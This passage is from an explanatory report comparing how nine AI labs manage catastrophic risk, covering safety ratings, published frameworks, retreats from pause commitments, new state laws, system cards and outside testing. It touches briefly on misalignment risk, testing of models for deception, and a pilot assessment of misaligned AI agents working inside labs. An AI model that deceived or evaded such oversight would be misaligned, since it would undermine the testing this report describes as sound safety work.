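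This method is easier to check than the Index's. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. Four people took part in the scoring or reviewed it. The scores are low throughout, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent.

| Lab | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, paper as revised in March 2026 |
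|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. The figures in the table are best treated as historical, because the paper assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The scores of the five labs show no link with age, with a rank correlation of exactly 0. The three established labs average 24.7 percent and the two newer ones 25 percent, although counting Anthropic as established would put that group 11 points ahead. The other four labs had no framework to score, and they split evenly between established (Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai) and newer (DeepSeek and Mistral). Some companies outside the nine also scored close to xAI despite being older. Microsoft and Amazon, which are far older and larger than xAI, scored 18 percent,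 and Nvidia scored 16, the same as xAI.

xAI's progress is the most interesting part of the history. When SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, xAI came last of six companies with a score of 0 out of 5, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Meta and Mistral also earned the label "very weak". By July 2025 xAI was two percentage points behind Google DeepMind. SaferAI had changed its method in the meantime, having at first considered all public documents, so one can't measure the improvement precisely. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described the July exercise as a review of the documents in which companies outline their risk management, and a new company can write such a document in a few months.

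A lab may not follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They acknowledge that their scores measure whether a commitment is present, so a lab can score well with thresholds set too high to catch anything. A lab with good internal practice but sparse documentation will score lower than it deserves. They also say Meta outscored Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases that left it free to decide later.

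SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest, which the paper discloses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, and that framework came third with 24 percent. G42 is not among the nine labs, so this doesn't affect the comparison here.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch was broader. It listed actions that would reduce the risk of catastrophe and scored companies on whether they had taken them. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so it too is no longer current.

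In the July 2025 version, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave xAI 28 percent for sharing information about risks and incidents, below Anthropic (35) and OpenAI (32) but above Google DeepMind (13) and Meta (0). For planning, Google DeepMind led with 26 percent and Anthropic had 14, while OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all had 0. The differences were small in the hardest categories, where Stein-Perlman gave no company more than 14 percent for preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse, or more than 5 percent for protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments.

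AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20 percent, whereas SaferAI rated the two almost level. Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings complement one another because they measure different things. That seems right, but it means that whether Meta is less safe than Google DeepMind depends on the measure.

The ratings also share some sources. The Index takes its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence, and its Existential Safety domain uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. SaferAI and the Index both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the Index's result is not fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's, even though the Index's panel did its own scoring.

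### Raters who worry about AI

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI, so it is not a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members share its concerns. Russell warned of AI dangers at a United Nations conference the same week the Index came out, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute itself organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

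The institute responds that it leaves the grading to outside experts, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments" and that letting them choose the weights is in tension with treating every company consistently. It also openly wants to change what companies do, by creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the institute still selects the panel, the indicators and the evidence. SaferAI and Stein-Perlman, who writes of being worried about an existential catastrophe, provide little sceptical check.

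The grades allow a partial test of how much these views distort the comparison. The views should matter most in the Existential Safety domain, but all six labs below the top three received an F there. Removing that domain would leave the top three where they are and change little among the rest. A reader with no interest in speculative risks could instead use only the Current Harms domain, where the rank correlation between age and letter grade is 0.56, somewhat lower than for the Index as a whole but in the same direction. The panel's concerns probably lower grades overall more than they favour old labs over new ones.

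Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the Index penalises open models like its own, whose users can build in the controls they need. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is close to impossible with open weights. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework and do well on safety benchmarks, and Mistral's failures there also counted against it. Z.ai scored higher than xAI, although Z.ai's models are mostly open and xAI's current ones are closed.

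### Labs that disclose and labs that don't

In most domains, missing information lowers a company's grade, whatever the reason for the gap. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice when companies control what they reveal. It says it chose indicators for which meaningful evidence exists, and it leaves out some important matters, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It also cannot verify what companies do disclose, so it has to assume that official reports are true, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved".

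Reviewers sometimes interpreted a lack of information differently. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate in Governance and Accountability, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against staff. The institute gives the panel a summary of Chinese regulation so that reviewers do not mistake a different legal system for a lack of care.

Disclosure can also expose a lab to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external tests relate to its internal use of a model. It said outsiders had finished testing only after staff had used the model broadly for a period. The Index then recommended that OpenAI evaluate these risks earlier, a criticism it could not have made of a company that had said nothing.

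Overall, though, the five companies that answered the survey ranked above all four that didn't. Those that answered averaged 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the rest. This gap of 1.25 is larger than the one between established and newer labs, even when Anthropic counts as established.

Answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, but this explains very little of the difference. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, full marks for taking part would add at most 0.07 to an overall score. The answers matter more as evidence in other domains. For example, Google DeepMind and Meta used the survey to share details of policies they had not published in full.

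Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs the institute, told Axios that participation "shows that they care", and contrasted it with the lack of interest in the early editions. But participation has not grown lately. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), written for the institute, reports that five companies also took part in the winter 2025 survey, out of only eight.

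The established labs were more open than the newer ones. Four of the five established labs answered in 2026, compared with one of the four newer ones. The two exceptions are Alibaba Cloud, an established lab that didn't answer and came sixth, and Anthropic, a newer one that did and came first. In both cases the score matched the lab's openness rather than its age. Alibaba can't have lacked the staff to answer, since its parent is one of the largest companies in China and the much smaller Z.ai replied. But two labs can't show whether answering leads to a higher score, because a company with good safety practice also has more reason to answer questions about it.

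## What the published safety frameworks commit each lab to

The Index and SaferAI graded safety frameworks, but a grade doesn't show what a lab has promised to do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish their own. Four more have since joined the agreement, according to METR's comparison of the published frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

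Seven of the nine labs signed at Seoul: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised that, in an extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

Five of the seven have published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai had not done so by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. So one newer lab and one established lab missed the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign at Seoul, had no framework by then either.

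| Lab | First framework | Latest version | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
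| Meta | 2025 | By June 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control |
| xAI | 2025 | By June 2026 | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in the first half of 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a cyberattack threshold, even though Anthropic is the highest-rated lab. Anthropic says it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and handles others elsewhere.

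METR looked for nine elements in each framework, such as thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. In December 2025 the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine. xAI's had six and lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a schedule for testing. The established labs and Anthropic therefore score higher than xAI, but the count records only whether a framework covers a subject, not how strongly.

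### A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case where a lab's tests find that a new model gives someone with an ordinary science degree serious help toward a biological weapon.

| Lab | Next step under the published text | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its current ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
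| OpenAI | Put strong safeguards against misuse and theft in place before release | Chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Write a safety case and get it approved before broad release | An internal governance body, whose independence from executives is unclear |
| Meta | Reduce the risk, or stop development if it is critical and Meta cannot reduce it (2025 wording) | Company leadership; Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes |
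| xAI | No binding step | Nobody named |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No published rule as of June 2026 | Nobody named |

Before any of this applies, the lab has to decide whether its model has crossed the threshold, and labs measure "serious help" against different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the model with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so OpenAI cannot call its model harmless on the grounds that a rival's model already gives the same help. Google DeepMind uses a similar baseline, a world without generative AI.

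Meta's 2025 thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that wording, a company could argue that help available elsewhere doesn't count, and the argument would get easier each time a competitor released a dangerous model. Anthropic asks whether the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It gives no baseline year for this threshold, but for a higher one, on new kinds of weapon, it uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

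OpenAI sets out its procedure in the most detail. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed OpenAI's High threshold or whether the group needs more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways someone could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the evidence that the protection works.

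OpenAI can make its case by showing that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, that monitoring will catch misuse early enough, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The advisory group recommends for or against release, and the chief executive decides. OpenAI can continue training the model throughout, as long as it meets the required security standard. It promises to halt development only if a model reaches a higher level, Critical, for example by enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new biological threat.

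A commentary on the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so OpenAI has committed to less than it might appear. This seems right, because a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk depends almost entirely on who judges what is sufficient.

Anthropic would have less to do after such a finding because it already runs the relevant protections on its current models. These protections include automated filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them. It expects them to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but does not guarantee this because attackers adapt. It must also publish a new risk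 analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those covered by its published analyses.

Google DeepMind has recently begun to act before a model reaches a danger threshold. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to an updated announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, describes these as earlier warning levels at which the company assesses a risk and takes proportionate measures. The same revision raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders, well-funded criminal groups and other non-state attackers. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before a broad release.

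The four labs without a framework might still respond well. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba for having safety staff both in the team that builds Qwen and in its wider security department, and Z.ai for having some arrangements for responding to incidents. But neither company has published a framework that outsiders could check its conduct against. The institute's reviewers also criticised the three Chinese labs for deferring to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

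This is more serious because these four labs publish the weights of many of their models. OpenAI's three main arguments for safety are monitoring, trusted access and refusal training. Once a model's weights are public, the first two are unavailable and the third is much weaker. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change that calls for a new assessment, and says its tests should then account for attackers retraining the model. A lab that specialises in open weights needs such a rule more than OpenAI does.

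### Who decides and who checks

In most cases, executives who also want to release the model make the final decision. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the advisory group, directly or through a delegate, and can reject its advice or act without it. The institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove this power. OpenAI's board is the one formal check above the chief executive, and it can reverse a decision or order a different course.

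Anthropic gives its board a narrower role. The company assesses the danger from its models in periodic Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve these reports and any resulting plans, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company needs explicit approval from both bodies only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic's board presumably keeps its ordinary power over management, but OpenAI's published framework gives its board a clearer right to reverse a release.

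The institute's reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment independently of the company's executives. They recommended that the company appoint an executive responsible for risk and arrange an independent audit.

xAI's framework has the weakest governance of the five. It names no final decision-maker and sets up no body to oversee the decision. It does contain numerical thresholds, which most rivals lack, but xAI introduces them as measures that it "may utilize". METR counted xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a deployment, whereas the institute's reviewers found no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. A framework can contain a condition of this kind and still leave nobody responsible for applying it, so both assessments could be correct. An xAI employee holding a failed test result would not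 learn from the framework who has to act on it.

None of the five frameworks gives an outsider a veto. Anthropic has the most developed rules for outside review. It must commission a review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The trust can also request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewer. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish its disagreements. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

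OpenAI promises outside testing of capabilities when it judges that a deployment needs deeper tests and when testing is "available and feasible", so it decides for itself when the promise applies. The institute's reviewers also asked Meta to set up a way to audit its framework. A company founded in 2021 therefore has the best provisions for outside checks, while two established labs still need to add an audit.

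### How four labs weakened their promises to pause

A commitment to pause is the hardest promise in a framework to keep, because a company that pauses could lose its position in the market. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pause commitments.

Anthropic made the clearest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if the measures weren't ready in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and will not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

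Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level has contained that risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Both promises apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, those that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost or that help double the pace of AI progress. The biological weapon finding would not trigger either promise. Neither promise would apply if a rival with poor safeguards were close behind, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

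Anthropic's reason is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is serious and resembles the racing models in which a leader holds back only when it is far enough ahead. But every company can consider itself careful, and if they all reason this way, none will pause, even when each would have preferred a general halt.

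Anthropic's old promise was also less absolute than many people thought. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic warned that it might relax its requirements if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The rewritten policy made that possible exception the default.

OpenAI weakened its commitments less. Its original framework (OpenAI, 2023) allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those at "high" or lower. The 2025 version still requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level, but only until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Its stated reason is that such a release could raise the danger everywhere and limit how much OpenAI's precautions can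 achieve.

OpenAI can use the exception only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's rewrite has no equivalent limits and rests on what competitors may do in future, whereas OpenAI's exception requires an actual release. OpenAI's text is firmer on this provision, even though the Index grades Anthropic's framework slightly higher.

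OpenAI's framework, however, is now out of date. In 2025 the company expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached that level for cyberattacks. By then the company had only promised an update, two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Citing the company's announcement, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

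In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) committed to pausing development or deployment, or else introducing further protocols, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. It never promised a strict pause. According to ConductAtlas, the company now adds that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. That is true of protection against theft, since a thief can steal from the least secure lab, but it also gives the company a reason to wait for others. The institute's reviewers asked the company to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing.

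Meta's 2025 wording was the plainest of the four, saying the company would "stop development" if a model reached a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. The institute includes Meta among the companies that have since retreated. It also says that some of the four cited their competitors' conduct, but does not specify which of the four did.

The reviewers called these changes a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally. They also doubted the labs' more recent support for a pause. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these endorsements all depend on several companies in several countries stopping together under terms each can verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals don't define what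 would start or end the pause.

The established labs and Anthropic retreated from stronger commitments than the other newer labs had made, so their retreat does not show that they are less trustworthy. By METR's count, xAI's framework had no condition for halting development, so xAI had much less to weaken. Mistral and Z.ai made the general promise at Seoul but never published the thresholds needed to put it into effect. The retreat does show that a long research history did not keep labs from weakening a commercially costly promise.

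### Frameworks that the law now requires

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks voluntarily before the Seoul summit, while Meta and xAI published theirs later, after promising to. Early publication is therefore some evidence of a lab's own choices. It favours OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are established, and Anthropic, whose classification as a newer lab is disputed. It doesn't favour established labs as a group, because Meta published about as late as xAI.

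Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each company chooses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, though the law covers how it sets and assesses them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits would provide an outside check, which most of the frameworks lack.

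The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. In summer 2025, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not sign.

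Mistral received a failing grade for frameworks, but it signed the code and may have a framework that the public cannot see. The code requires companies to give their frameworks to EU regulators, but to publish a summary only where this is needed to deal with the risks. An unpublished framework would be better than none, though it would not fulfil the promise Mistral made at Seoul. Meta has published a framework but has not signed the code.

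OpenAI publishes one framework for its voluntary commitments and another for its legal obligations, which makes it unusually easy to tell the two apart. The second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy California's law and the EU code.

| | *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI's own) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (for legal compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
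| Manipulation of people | Left to other company policies since 2025 | Included, but the approach is "exploratory" |
| Loss of control | Mostly through AI self-improvement, with other forms still under research | A category of its own |
| Explicit exception if a rival has weaker safeguards | Yes | No |

The legal document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk than OpenAI's own framework, and it bars deployment when the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, so the document's lack of an exception for rivals may matter less than it appears. Even so, the comparison suggests that regulation has added coverage OpenAI had left out. OpenAI may go further than the law in other areas, and its own framework does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

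As these duties take effect, publishing a framework becomes weaker evidence of how much a lab cares about safety. xAI might have published its framework because its attitude changed or only because it needs to do business in California, and the text doesn't show which. Commitments beyond the legal minimum, such as Anthropic's detailed rules for choosing outside reviewers, are stronger evidence.

Legal force could also lead companies to promise less in their frameworks, since they must comply with what they write. The timing only partly supports this. The month after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not, but it gives a different reason and keeps separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI added its exception for rivals in April 2025, before California passed the law.

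## What each lab discloses when it releases a model

Labs use safety frameworks to make promises about future models, and system cards to report what they found when they tested a particular model. A system card published weeks after launch comes too late to warn the model's first users.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, discloses a great deal. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is only for vetted users. Anthropic tested how far the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it admitted some uncertainty about the second conclusion.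 It also rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low". The card is more credible because neither admission helps sell the model.

Anthropic launched the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card was out within two days, by which time Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card covers tests by METR and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, although no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher biological threshold but asks what score would have crossed it, since Anthropic published many results without explaining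 that judgement.

xAI's announcement of Grok 4.7 in September 2026 gave a different kind of evidence. According to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, the company said the model had set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test whether a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. Such results concern safeguards and are no substitute for dangerous-capability evaluations.

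### The flagship releases of 2025

Labs change their habits from year to year, so it is fairest to compare releases from about the same time. All nine labs released a major model in 2025.

| Lab | Model | Safety document at launch | Dangerous-capability results | Outside tests before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | No; model card three weeks later | Brief at first, fuller by June | No testers named |
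| Meta | Llama 4 (April) | Model card | Conclusions without scores | No testers named |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August) | System card | Biology and chemistry; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | METR, UK AI Security Institute and others |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3 (April) | No | None | None reported |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (July) | No | None | None reported |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May) | System card | Weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy | Apollo Research, UK and US government institutes |
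| xAI | Grok 4 (July) | No; model card six weeks later | Biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, in the later card | None reported |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January) | No | None | None reported |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (December) | No | None | None reported |

In this table, a lab's age does not reliably predict how much it discloses. Only OpenAI, an established lab, and Anthropic, whose classification is disputed, published detailed results at launch and named outside testers. Alibaba and Z.ai, both established, were among the labs that disclosed least, and they disclosed no more than the newer labs DeepSeek and Mistral.

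Google's lapse with Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard to blame on inexperience, because the company had been publishing model documentation for years. It released the model on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card on 16 April, with little detail about dangerous capabilities. Google called the March version experimental, although the public could already use it. xAI took about twice as long to publish a card for Grok 4, which it released on 9 July and documented on 20 August, but it had far fewer staff than Google.

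OpenAI had lapses that year too. It launched its deep research agent in early February and published the system card about three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Like Google's "experimental" label, this reasoning let the company decide when its promise applied. California's SB 53 has since required by law a report at launch for new frontier models, which leaves less room for such decisions.

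Both late labs had improved by November 2025. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a model card and a separate report on the dangers its framework covers. It named the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, among the outsiders involved. xAI published a model card on the day it launched Grok 4.1. xAI was two years old and Google much older, but both corrected the same fault within months, which suggests that criticism or the approach of regulation mattered more than experience.

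DeepSeek added details about safety to its R1 paper in response to reviewers for *Nature*. The version that the journal published in September 2025 included safety tests missing from the original paper. By then the model had been available to download for eight months, so the results could inform researchers but could not affect the decision to release it.

### Chinese developers and the 857 models

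SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has done the largest count of safety disclosures. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main findings.

| Disclosure | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result that matches a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
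| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The company published the result only after launch for 22 of the 31 models that had one. Another 13 models presumably had some safety disclosure, but SemiAnalysis could not match any result to them.

The count covers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. It averages 95 models per company, so most cannot have been flagships. Nobody would expect a full set of weapons tests for every small or specialised model, and a company that releases many of them will have a lower percentage than one that releases a few large ones. Without a matching count for American and European companies, we can't tell from the 3.6 percent how far China lags behind. But nine results at or before launch in more than five years is very few, even for the major models alone.

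The totals also combine technology giants with start-ups, so we can't tell from them which kind discloses more. A little evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which judged Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. Alibaba is much larger than Z.ai, but if its size gives it an advantage in testing, the public has seen little of the result.

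Companies may also run tests that they don't publish. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the website LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source who claimed that DeepSeek evaluates its models for dangerous capabilities before release but doesn't publish the evaluations. The essay puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests at less than one in five. One anonymous claim is weak evidence, and even if the tests exist, outsiders could not judge whether DeepSeek acted on the results.

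CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese state, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025, including two from DeepSeek. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the institute's tests have identified high risks, but most of the reported results are anonymous. Customers therefore can't tell which models to avoid, though the companies can still learn from the results. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that Chinese law requires content labels and incident reports, which gives Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western ones in a few areas.

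### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and its academic partners, is a broader measure of openness. It scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, including all of the nine labs except Z.ai.

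| Lab | Group | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Newer (disputed) | 46 |
| Google | Established | 41 |
| OpenAI | Established | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 32 |
| Meta | Established | 31 |
| Alibaba | Established | 26 |
| Mistral | Newer | 18 |
| xAI | Newer | 14 |

The four established labs average 33 and the four newer ones 27.5. If Anthropic counts as established instead, the averages are 36 and 21. The established group also scores higher in the AI Safety Index, but DeepSeek, which got an F there, scores slightly above Meta and clearly above Alibaba here.

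DeepSeek does better partly because this index gives a lot of weight to matters other than safety, such as training data and computing power, on which DeepSeek publishes a fair amount. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* examines such disclosures closely. For example, DeepSeek said that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pre-training its V3 model. CRFM accepted that this clarified where the data came from, but objected that it did not separate pages DeepSeek had collected itself from public datasets it had reused.

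Labs that release open weights are not necessarily open about other things. Meta and Mistral built their reputations on open weights, yet Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31, and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Part of the drop may be due to new and harder indicators that the researchers had introduced, as the average across all companies also fell, from 58 to just over 40. IBM, which is far older than any of the nine labs but does not compete at the frontier, had the highest score, at 95. Writer, a start-up founded in 2020 that sells to businesses, scored 72. IBM and Writer are very different in age, so their high scores may instead reflect demand from business customers for this kind of documentation.

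### What outside testing involves

A claim that outsiders tested a model can refer to many kinds of testing. METR (2026) is unusually frank about how it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research. METR worked without pay and had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

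METR ran only a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. In another, it worked on a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. This falls short of an independent audit, but METR learned more by combining a few tests with data that only Anthropic had than it would have from ten days of testing alone.

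Testing just before a public launch also misses the period when a lab's own staff are already using the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers that period, with a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than a report on one model at release. All the participants except Anthropic were established labs, which counts in that group's favour.

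Outsiders can also test open-weight models without the developer's help. For example, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, has assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and published both favourable and unfavourable findings about its safeguards. Such tests make the public less dependent on what the developer chooses to report, but they can't replace testing before launch because the weights are already public by the time outsiders test them.

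### Whether the claims hold up

Anthropic's disclosures have received the closest published scrutiny. METR has reviewed parts of both Anthropic Risk Reports, the first from February 2026 and the second, *Risk Report* (2026), from August.

In its review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It was persuaded by evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

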